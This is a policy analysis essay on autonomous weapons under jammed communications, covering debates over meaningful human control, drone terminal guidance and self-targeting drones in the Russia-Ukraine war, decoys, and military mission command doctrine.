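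Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in only the policy loop for control to be meaningful. If a commander orders a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, the attacks follow from the commander's decision, even though nobody selected the individual vehicles.

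The weapon might hit a bulldozer by mistake. Wood compares this to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians could be inside. The soldier doesn't control exactly whom the grenade harms but does control the grenade, and can be responsible for throwing it. Wood adds that strictly requiring live control over every attack would rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades.

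He also thinks a live link can give a false sense of control. An operator who simply accepts a targeting program's recommendations may exercise less judgment than a commander who planned an attack carefully and then lost contact. This fits the earlier concern that approving targets can become a reflex.

Wood's argument is convincing against the view that control always requires a live link, but it is less reassuring about attacks in places that change quickly. A grenade explodes within seconds, so the soldier's knowledge of the building is nearly up to date. An anti-tank weapon might search for an hour, during which a road crew could start night work with bulldozers. The commander's limits would have been sensible at launch, but they would not protect the crew, and nobody could change them. Wood accepts that longer times and distances will probably require more precautions. He also says that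 his argument about control is not a general case for using these weapons.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Wood is answering, set a higher standard. They argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and that autonomous weapons aren't flexible enough to do so. Wood replies that international law doesn't require this of any weapon. That is a good defence of an artillery shell, which lands roughly where its crew aimed it, but a weaker one of a weapon that spends an hour choosing among vehicles its crew never saw, because much more depends on how that weapon responds to what it finds.

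One way to strengthen the earlier decision is to make it far more detailed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations of what the weapon might encounter. The simulations could slow down events that would happen too fast for a person to follow in battle, or speed up a long and uneventful mission.

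The directive would describe the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions the commander has authorised and who is responsible for each function. During the mission, the weapon would compare its surroundings with the situations in the directive and act only as the directive allowed. It would record its actions and send the record to the commander when contact resumed.

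In the school bus case, such a directive could forbid an attack if a civilian vehicle is within 100 metres of the launcher. That would improve on a bare list of targets, but only if the software can recognise the bus. In Devitt's example of failed recognition, software might classify an object as an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is a set of cardboard wheels that the enemy placed as a decoy.

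Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but, as Devitt acknowledges, a good deal of evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed, and the right decision can change quickly with the patient's condition. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that a weapon, unlike a patient's life, can be restricted to a small set of situations. The idea is therefore most promising for narrow tasks, such as sending a torpedo to disable one ship, and least promising for a long search over a populated area.

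Others want people to be able to intervene after launch. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp expect states to use fully autonomous weapons but argue that commanders need a way to override them. They recall a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack, although the computers rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and reporting it could have led to a nuclear war. Rules written beforehand might not have allowed for that judgment.

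Jensen and Sharp also argue that commanders can't be responsible for an errant weapon if they can't turn it off. This seems too strong, because a gunner who carelessly fires a shell into a town is responsible even though nobody can stop the shell. Their argument is stronger for a weapon that keeps selecting new targets after launch. But an override needs a link, so communications denial removes it when a commander may want it most. A timer that disables the weapon is a partial substitute. It works without a link, but it can't stop an attack if a bus arrives before the time is up.

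### Regaining permission when the link returns

A jammed link may fail and recover several times in one flight. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence behind them fails, but regain them slowly. A permission is an action the software may carry out without new human input, such as tracking or attacking a target.

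The simplest design would restore every permission as soon as the signal or the camera picture improved. Oktenli warns that the weapon could then switch rapidly between being allowed to attack and not. An enemy could exploit this by jamming in short bursts to influence when the weapon may fire. Engineers solve a similar problem in heating systems by turning the heat on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 don't keep switching it.

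Oktenli proposes that a weapon should need good evidence over a period of time, confirmation from an independent source, a new order from an operator, or some combination of these to regain a permission. The requirements would depend on the mission. A weapon defending a base against a mass attack might regain permission faster than one circling near civilians. Testers would jam and deceive the weapon and record when it lost and regained each permission.

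If a weapon must have 30 seconds of unbroken contact before it may attack again, an enemy could keep it from attacking with a one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds. The jammer would transmit only about 3% of the time, which would make it harder to find. Requiring a new order from the operator instead avoids this problem, because even over CODE's 50-kilobit link the order would take only a few milliseconds to send and could fit between bursts.

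The operator also needs to know what the new order applies to. Oktenli would tie each permission to the particular track, sensor picture and software version that justified it. In the bus example, an operator might approve the launcher just before the camera loses it behind trees. If the software then detects a large vehicle on the other side, the old approval should not carry over, because that vehicle may be the bus. The weapon would have to send a new picture or establish in some other reliable way that it had found the launcher again.

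The most obvious objection to restricting a weapon when its link fails is that an enemy could protect an area by jamming it continuously. Oktenli replies that full permission doesn't defeat the jamming and only allows the weapon to attack on worse evidence. He would let the weapon keep any permission for which it still has good evidence. It could go on navigating, tracking and relaying data, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

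A weapon that loses its link can keep its permission to attack a target that a person has already chosen, such as a bridge, because losing the link doesn't make the bridge harder to identify. But a drone looking for trucks that nobody has seen yet may need an operator to approve each one, and continuous jamming would then protect the trucks. An army that requires this approval has to accept some missed attacks. How many depends partly on how well software can find and recognise trucks by itself, because letting a drone attack without approval would add few successful attacks if it often picked the wrong vehicle.

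## What autonomy did where links were jammed

Most drones in Ukraine that keep flying after losing contact with their pilots are heading for a target a pilot chose. Software keeps them on target for the last few hundred metres, as it did with the Bumblebee at Borysivka. Both armies use this technique, called terminal guidance, in daily combat. Far fewer drones carry software that also picks the target. Russia has sent such drones against Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine has tested its own.

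### How target lock works

On an FPV drone, terminal guidance usually comes as an add-on module. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's main studies of autonomy in this war, explained in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a 2025 event, that the module sometimes consists of a camera and a chip. It helps the pilot recognise objects and then flies the last stretch. The pilot still has to bring the drone to the area, find a target and decide to attack it. A typical attack then goes like this:

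1. The software compares the camera's picture with the kinds of object its makers trained it on, and marks possible targets on the pilot's screen. Simpler modules skip this and let the pilot mark anything in view.
2. The pilot locks on by choosing one object, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In every new frame, perhaps 30 times a second, the software looks for the best match near the object's last position. It keeps updating the stored image, because the object grows and changes shape as the drone gets closer.
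4. The autopilot steers to keep the object at the aiming point. If a truck drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. This needs neither GPS nor a pilot, so it continues if the link fails.
5. If smoke or a tree hides the object, the software predicts where it should reappear and searches around that point until it finds a good enough match or gives up.

A drone is most likely to switch away from the target its pilot chose when it loses sight of that target and has to find it again. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 28 metres during two seconds behind trees, and it may brake or turn while hidden, so the software has to accept a match anywhere within 28 metres of where the truck disappeared. If a second truck of the same type is that close, the drone may hit the wrong one.

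Target lock also helps when nobody is jamming. Operators control the Hornet strike drone, for example, through a Starlink terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th RAID drone regiment, said the signal can disappear when the drone turns sharply or dives steeply (Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, 2026). The tracking software then finishes the attack without further commands.

The pilot can lock on only while video is still arriving, so a module that must be within 400 metres of its target is of little use against a tank whose jammer ruins the picture from 600 metres. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, locks on from 400 metres, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS found that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 72 kilometres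 an hour, a drone takes 20 seconds to cover 400 metres and 50 seconds to cover a kilometre.

Longer ranges are difficult because the target is small in the picture. At one kilometre, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a scene two kilometres wide. If the picture is 640 pixels across, a seven-metre tank spans about two pixels. At 400 metres it spans between five and six, and at 100 metres about 22. With a 30-degree view and 1,280 pixels, the tank would span about 17 pixels at one kilometre, but the pilot would see much less of the surroundings.

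### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The share of drones that hit their targets rises from around 10–20% without autonomous navigation to around 70–80% with it, so a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the software flies the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres.

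These rates look different beside the ones that frontline crews have given.

| Drones | Success | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% hit | CSIS |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% hit | CSIS |
| Radio FPV drones of one team, 2024–25 | 43% hit | Jajcay |
| Radio FPV drones, May 2025 | As few as 30% reached the target | Yas of the Azov brigade |
| Fibre-optic FPV drones, May 2025 | About 50% hit | Yas |

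Jajcay's team lost 31% of its sorties to jamming. About three in five of the rest hit, for an overall success rate of 43%. If guidance had kept every jammed drone on course, and those drones had hit as often as the others, the rate would have been 62%. That is nearly 50% more hits, a large benefit for one small module but far less than a three- or fourfold improvement.

The gain that CSIS reports is possible only from a much lower starting rate. The study attributes that low rate partly to jamming and partly to unskilled pilots, and software that takes over the final approach helps with both. The figures may therefore be realistic for new pilots in a heavily jammed sector, but they don't measure the effect of jamming alone. Ukrainian forces also expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point on the target. No rate in the table comes from a trial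 in which the same crews flew with and without the software against the same jammers.

The module makers who contributed to the CSIS figures had an interest in high numbers, but it is hard to doubt that autonomy helped drones reach their targets despite jamming. At Borysivka, jamming stopped two ordinary FPV drones, but the guided one got through. According to 24 Kanal, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks near Russian air bases during Operation Spider's Web in June 2025 lost their signal, continued along their programmed routes and hit the designated targets.

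### Numbers fielded

Russia began using machine vision on a combat drone, the Lancet-3, in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The institute describes Ukraine's machine-vision drones as a response to Russian electronic warfare. In June 2025 it judged that machine-vision drones could not yet tell targets apart without a person.

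Ukraine's Arms Monitor writes that guidance over the last few metres became standard in 2023. Purchases suggest that the technology was established but most drones lacked it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, according to CSIS, and built nearly two million drones of all kinds. That is about one in 200, although units and volunteers may have added modules themselves. The maker of the Bumblebee drone claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, in a pamphlet that The New York Times examined.

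Use of AI guidance has since grown. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Such strikes could still be a small share of the total.

The technology has also spread to larger aircraft. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, credits drones such as the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X with disrupting Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Their terminal lock makes them harder to stop by jamming, but it doesn't help if the link fails before the operator has found a target. When SpaceX's restrictions disconnected fast Ukrainian drones in October 2026, some of them could have finished a dive alone, but their operators could no longer guide them to where the dive would begin.

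### When the lock fails

CSIS lists sensor faults in bad weather and trouble following fast or camouflaged targets among the software's limits. When the Ukrainian ministry held its tests, it was looking for modules that could guide drones against moving vehicles, so these were evidently still a problem. A moving vehicle is harder to follow than a parked one because it can pass behind a house, and the software must then find it again.

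The drone may also follow the right object and still miss. Tracking locates the target in the picture but doesn't necessarily show what lies between it and the drone. The Bumblebee at Borysivka hit an outside wall, but a good pilot with a clear picture might have found a window to fly through.

All these failures happen within the last kilometre or so, and near an object that a person has looked at. That limits the damage a mistake can do, but someone standing beside the target is still in danger. When the software also picks the target, its mistakes can happen anywhere the drone can reach.

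### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that has appeared with and without a radio. In an April 2026 study of Russia's drone industry, CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U.

CSIS bases this on two kinds of evidence. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but none of the equipment an operator would need to control the drone. Observers also saw V2Us fly where jamming was heavy, select targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings, which let them stay together without a radio.

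The missing radio is solid evidence that nobody chose a target during the flight, but it doesn't show what the software was looking for. A drone with the same parts could fly to a preset place and dive at one building whose picture a technician had loaded beforehand. The reported behaviour in combat is better evidence that the software selected targets itself. CSIS worked from open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and checked its findings in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists. The evidence from combat still depends on how people on the ground interpreted a drone's movements, so the word "likely" seems right.

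Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* lists tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences as the V2U's likely targets and says that so far it can't be jammed. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes a similar, crudely built Russian drone. Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who examined it, found that it neither sent nor received signals and could attack targets on its own. Both accounts support the claim that jamming can't stop such a drone, but it is much less clear how often the drone finds a worthwhile target.

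### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented attack by a self-targeting drone took place on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage believe that it then chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

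The evidence is unusually detailed. Meduza (2026) summarises it:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are widely sold for robotics, inside drones of this type.
- The memory was not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists could see pictures of the terrain, which kept the drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it could recognise and attack.

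The code is the most important item, because the rest would also fit a drone that only uses its camera to navigate. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes Gerans that compare the ground with stored pictures to find their way when satellite navigation fails. This requires an image processor, but the drone does not have to choose a target. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in the Russian S-71M cruise missile in August, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but that alone does not show that the missile chooses its own targets. There is even more reason for caution about the MS001, an attack drone that the news aggregator Particle.news describes as hunting independently in swarms. Its wreckage contained a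 radio modem as well as a Jetson Orin, so an operator may have been in contact with it.

The Zaporizhzhia evidence has limits too. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other Molniyas, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine. But Meduza points out that The New York Times did not publish pictures of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza, The Insider and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) all retell the same investigation, so they don't confirm it independently.

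Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. She had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in her April study. Both statements can be true if those casualties were wounded rather than killed, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough.

The drone also had less freedom than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose which part of it to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Propane tanks don't move, so a planner could have picked them out on a satellite photograph before launch, and the lack of a link didn't force Russia to leave that choice to software.

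Jamming was probably not the only reason for leaving out the radio. Many Ukrainian detectors warn of drones by picking up their signals. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade these detectors. A drone without a radio also emits no radio signal that could reveal where its crew is.

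The drone never reached its target, the tanks, because it couldn't get round a building beside the station. This was a steering error rather than a recognition error, and a drone with ordinary terminal guidance could have made it too. But a pilot with live video might have seen the wall, or the people in front of it. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing the drones on fuel pumps, gas tanks and military recruitment centres. Most of these are civilian targets, and better recognition would not have made it lawful to attack those.

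### Ukrainian drones that search alone

Ukraine has at least one drone that chooses targets without any radio connection to a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described it in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, a New York Times interview from July 2026. He said that Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Testing such a weapon in Crimea is safer for Ukrainian infantry, most of whom are far away, but not for Crimean civilians.

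An earlier test became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes sending ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier. The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The article calls it a one-off test.

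If the account is accurate, software was choosing people to kill in 2024, well before the Molniyas reached Zaporizhzhia. But the evidence is much weaker, because it comes from one manufacturer, who wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) returned to the story in August and still included the qualifier "if confirmed". Two deaths from ten drones is also hard to interpret as a success rate without knowing whether the other drones found anything to attack.

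Reports can make drone swarms sound more autonomous than they were. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, based on a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike. They were already heading for that position, so coordinating the timing didn't require them to choose the target.

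### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

On Wednesday 2 December, Russian drones attacked Kyiv in daylight, for the second day in a row. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs. At about four in the afternoon, one or more struck the historic centre near the National Opera. The attack killed at least nine people and damaged the opera house, the German Embassy, four apartment buildings, an educational institution and 37 vehicles. Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, reported 47 injured, while UNITED24 Media reported 49.

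Beskrestnov said online the same day that Ukraine had protected the capital with one system that jammed satellite navigation and another that jammed radio control. Without either signal, he said, the drones were relying on their own guidance and attacking Kyiv practically "at random". He added that jamming cannot bring down a Shahed or redirect it.

This event fits the argument from communications denial better than any other in the war. A defender with plenty of power and fixed jammers blocked both the operator's link and GPS over a whole city. The attacker's drones continued without either, and people died. If Beskrestnov is right, jamming led Russia to switch its drones from human control to onboard targeting within a few weeks of the second system's arrival.

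That interpretation rests on a post by one official, Beskrestnov. NV and UNITED24 Media both rely on it and cite no wreckage, flight records or software that would show how the drones picked the places they hit. He is not a neutral witness, since he advises the government whose jamming systems he credits, and his post also argues that Ukraine needs more imported missiles to shoot the drones down. He is well placed to know what the jammers were doing, but not necessarily what was happening inside the drones.

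His account leaves room for at least three explanations:

- The drones searched for certain kinds of object, such as large buildings, and dived at something that matched.
- They tried to reach buildings that planners had chosen, by comparing the ground with stored pictures, and missed.
- They had lost all means of finding a target and dived wherever they happened to be.

Software selected targets only in the first case. Summarising Beskrestnov in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, Stanovych (2026) writes that the drones "strike wherever they happen to be", which is closer to the third case. NV reports Beskrestnov as saying that Shaheds that lose remote guidance normally look for a target until their fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different algorithm that day. The article doesn't explain the difference. A readable memory chip like the one in Zaporizhzhia could settle the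 question by showing which objects, if any, the software was trying to recognise.

The hits may not have been random either, since Russia might have aimed at the centre of Kyiv. The city covers about 840 square kilometres, so a drone that falls on it at random has about a one in 170 chance of landing in any given five square kilometres of the centre. The chance that at least one of 29 drones does so is at most about one in six, and lower if air defences shot some down. One hit beside the opera house is therefore unlikely but quite possible by chance. Wreckage from drones that air defences hit also falls unpredictably and can kill people.

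The drones' speed may have been a bigger difficulty for Kyiv that day than jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, reports that Ukraine had stopped a smaller share of jet drones than of slower ones for three nights running. Faster drones would have got through in greater numbers however they were guided.

If Beskrestnov's account is correct, onboard targeting kept the drones dangerous but did not restore what Russia had lost to jamming. *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (Shandra, 2026) describes a campaign against the power, water and bridges that keep Ukrainian cities running in winter. Random hits on parked cars and apartment buildings contribute little to that campaign. They do frighten people, but an attacker can do that without an image processor, as Germany did in 1944 with V-1 flying bombs guided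 by a gyroscope and a distance counter.

The attack doesn't show that Russia had no alternative, because a drone that navigates well by camera can reach a power station or a bridge without GPS or an operator. Russia had Gerans with such navigation by October, so either these jet drones lacked it or it worked badly over Kyiv. Russia could also have set the drones to crash outside the city once they could no longer navigate. Instead, someone chose before launch to have them go on and attack something if they lost their link.

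The episode shows that successful jamming can also endanger people in Ukraine, because a drone that can no longer find a power station may come down on a street instead. The jamming may still have saved lives overall by keeping the heating and water on, but nobody can yet compare the two effects.

### Decoys and wrong targets

CSIS reports that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, as long as its makers keep retraining it on new pictures. That may be true of familiar decoys, but every drone in a batch carries the same software. If a new decoy, such as a plywood rocket launcher, fools one drone, it will probably fool all of them until the next update, whereas a hundred pilots won't all make the same mistake.

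A captured drone can also help the other side design its decoys. Ukrainian specialists could tell what kinds of target a Molniya would attack because its data was unencrypted. CSIS mentions encryption as a way for Ukraine to stop Russia from copying Ukrainian software. Encryption would also keep the list of targets secret.

Cheap decoys can waste a large share of self-targeting drones even if the targeting software is fairly good. Suppose the software attacks 90% of the real launchers it encounters and 20% of the decoys. With one decoy per launcher, 82% of its attacks hit real launchers. With ten decoys per launcher, only 31% do. Adding decoys also makes a human pilot waste more attacks, but a pilot can ask a reconnaissance team whether a launcher has moved or fired recently. With terminal guidance, a decoy still has to fool the pilot first, because the pilot chooses the target before the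 software takes over.

Software can recognise an object correctly and still choose the wrong target if the category is too broad. Kramer gives "military truck" and "person" as examples of categories that software can learn, but "person" includes medics, prisoners and civilians. Some experts quoted in the same article argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell or an unguided bomb can't check what it is about to hit. Software that could only cancel an attack launched by a person would also provide that check, so the argument doesn't require drones to search for targets themselves.

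Friendly fire is a serious problem for such drones in Ukraine, where both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and armoured vehicles, along with ordinary pickup trucks and motorcycles. Software that correctly identifies a vehicle's model may still be unable to determine which army is using it. An order to destroy everything in an area is safe for an army's own troops only if none of them are there. The New York Times interview with Fedorov describes the front as overlapping zones, wider than the range of standard artillery, in which either army can kill anyone who moves. Soldiers in such a zone may move after the drone takes off, and a drone without a link can't receive their new positions.

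Public reports of self-targeting drones hitting their own side are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that they rarely do so, because there are few of these drones and armies have little reason to publicise such mistakes.

### Possible but unwanted

Many people who work with these drones don't want them to choose targets, even where they think it is possible. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes drones that are still flown by hand until the last part of the attack, although its headline translates as "Jamming is forcing AI drones into being in Ukraine". According to the report, full autonomy may be technically feasible but is hardly desirable militarily.

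Zhluktenko likewise stressed that Ukraine's drones were not fully autonomous weapons and that the operator makes the final choice of target. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said much the same of the Bumblebee, according to the news site LB.ua (2026). Its software helps pick out a target and holds it until impact, even under jamming, with or without a pilot. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as would help them fight, with humans deciding only whether to engage. Ukraine's rules still bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal.

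Others want more autonomy. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, who long headed Ukraine's military intelligence, called for systems "capable of independently identifying targets", as UNITED24 Media reported. He said both sides had pushed existing methods of control close to their limits. A drone could meet Budanov's description and still wait for a person's approval before attacking. Kokhanovskyy's proposal is clearer because he wants to change the rule itself. Fedorov told The New York Times that if he moved to the private sector, he would consider working on the self-targeting drone, among other technologies.

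## Planning to fight out of contact

Armies planned for lost contact long before they had drones. Enemy fire could cut telephone wires and stop messengers, so commanders learned to explain what an attack was meant to achieve and let officers who were cut off work out the rest. Some American officers now propose giving drones similar instructions. Whether that makes sense depends on what the cut-off officers had besides their instructions.

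### Mission command

The American term for this way of giving orders is mission command. The main reference is the U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), which still appears to be in force. The commander writes a short statement of intent, usually giving the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that should exist when it ends. Subordinates then decide how to do their part. The method comes from nineteenth-century Prussia, whose chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, thought no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

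When the situation changes, an officer who has time and can still reach headquarters should report the change and recommend a response. An officer who lacks either time or contact is, in the manual's words, "required, not just permitted" to depart from orders that no longer fit, as long as the new action serves the commander's intent.

The manual's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked anything nearby that looked German or Italian. They tore down communications lines, set up roadblocks and overcame 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. The highest German estimates put their strength at ten times the true number. The Army took this account from a popular military website and uses it to teach a lesson, so it is not a balanced history.

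Nobody had given the paratroopers a list of these targets. They chose targets by class, and a weapon that did the same would be autonomous under the American directive. Advocates of autonomy can therefore fairly say that armies already accept target selection by people who are out of contact.

But the manual advises commanders to vary how much control they keep according to the unit's training, how far they trust it, how well it understands the situation, and how much legal or ethical ambiguity it will face. A pursuit leaves a lot of room for initiative, while an air assault needs close coordination.

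NATO has adopted the same approach. A summary of its main doctrine, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AJP-01, Allied Joint Doctrine*, bases mission command on trust, mutual understanding and clear communication. Commanders have to establish all three before the link fails.

Armed forces have found it hard to prepare even people to fight out of contact. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reports on 52 student research projects about mission command, which identified excessive bureaucracy at home bases as one obstacle. Lostumbo's *Airmen Out Paced* warns that the US Air Force expects airmen to "pick up the pieces" when networks and chains of command break, but has not yet reorganised to make that possible. At a 2016 NATO conference, the German general Joachim Wundrak said that the alliance had unintentionally let some skills decline during the war in Afghanistan (JAPCC, *Joint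 Air & Space Power*, conference proceedings).

### Four ways to send an order

Armies also plan backup links so that units rarely lose contact completely. The American method is a PACE plan, which MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) breaks into four methods of communication: the primary is the best, the alternate is common but less good, the contingency may be slow or unreliable, and the emergency is a last resort. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) advises public safety organisations to keep the plan as simple as possible and practise it.

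Torrence (2025), in *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)*, gives an example for an army division and its brigades:

- **Primary:** shared digital rooms that carry maps, orders and files of up to one megabyte.
- **Alternate:** a satellite link that transmits for 30 to 60 seconds at a time and carries only short, structured data.
- **Contingency:** a military data link, low-orbit satellites or a disguised mobile-phone connection, used for the positions of units and targets.
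- **Emergency:** long-range shortwave radio, a courier, a liaison officer or orders on paper.

Each method carries less data than the one before it, but even the last can carry an order. Each also has its own way of proving who sent the message. A courier, for example, carries a physical token.

A weapon could use a plan like this, except that a missile cannot receive a written message by hand. It might send video while it can, then switch to still pictures, and finally only listen for a short order.

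The backups help most if they fail independently. If each of four methods has a 30% chance of failing, all four fail less than 1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance of an attack that disables all of them at once, the chance of losing all four rises to nearly 6%. MITRE warns that a cyberattack can spread from one network to others that depend on it, and that American plans now have to work through region-wide outages.

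Official planners treat weak links as normal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's communications manual covers operations in degraded and denied conditions. The current edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Communication and Information Systems* (2024) gives common guidance on how to structure, run and secure the alliance's networks. At a 2025 conference in Honolulu reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications, an official from US Army Pacific discussed preparing for "denied, degraded, intermittent and low-bandwidth" conditions. All but the first of these leave some kind of link. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* likewise predicts that enemies will break up communications into short, irregular bursts, and recommends using commander's intent to coordinate during the gaps.

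### China's buried cables and central command

Chinese military theorists expect command networks and sensors to be the main targets in a future war, according to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025). They want to paralyse the enemy's networks and keep their own working. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has built an extensive underground network of fibre-optic cable, supplemented by satellites and shortwave radio. Kania considers this system more resilient than the American and NATO systems from which China learned. The cables protect communication between headquarters and bases, but a drone over the sea still needs a radio or satellite link.

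Outsiders know less about what Chinese units would do if they were cut off. China announced a new joint doctrine in November 2020, according to CNA's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (2021). The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series includes a translation of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, a major text by China's National Defense University. Western accounts rely heavily on texts like this and on articles by Chinese officers, which are better evidence of what officers are debating than of what units can do.

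Cheng (2022) testified to a US congressional commission that Chinese joint operations require a single command structure and a single integrated network. This makes the network a tempting target. Some Chinese researchers therefore want more mission command, but the Communist Party prefers to control the military from the centre. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that Xi Jinping's centralisation of power conflicts with the mission command that China's doctrine prescribes.

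Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly. If the PLA adopted it fully, cutting China's networks would do less damage. If it adopted it only partly, some units might exceed their authority in a crisis. If it stayed centralised, its decisions would be slower and worse. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) quotes the underlying RAND study's prediction of "greater resilience" if the PLA fully embraces mission command.

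A government that distrusts its officers' initiative might prefer to delegate to machines, which have no political loyalties, but it may be just as unwilling to let software improvise. CNAS (2021) reports that both China and Russia were centralising and automating their command systems. Those systems help headquarters direct many forces quickly, which is different from letting a cut-off missile choose its target.

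### A lieutenant and a weapon

Suppose a lieutenant has orders to stop rocket launchers from using a crossroads, and loses contact with headquarters. When the platoon arrives, the launchers have gone and ambulances are using it. The lieutenant will probably hold fire and look for another way to stop the launchers.

A weapon in the same position would have to recognise that its orders no longer made sense, which is harder than recognising an ambulance. A programmer can forbid attacks on ambulances but can't list every reason to abandon a plan. Friendly troops might already hold the crossroads, or the launchers' crews might be surrendering. Mission command exists because, in the words of the U.S. Army manual, "No plan can account for every possibility".

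Knowledge of the plan is easier to supply. Engineers can load a weapon with maps, boundaries, the positions of friendly units and a list of priorities. This information goes out of date after launch, but a missile that flies for 20 minutes may have fresher information than a platoon that has been cut off for a day. The platoon's lieutenant, however, can learn about changes by talking to a neighbouring unit or questioning a prisoner.

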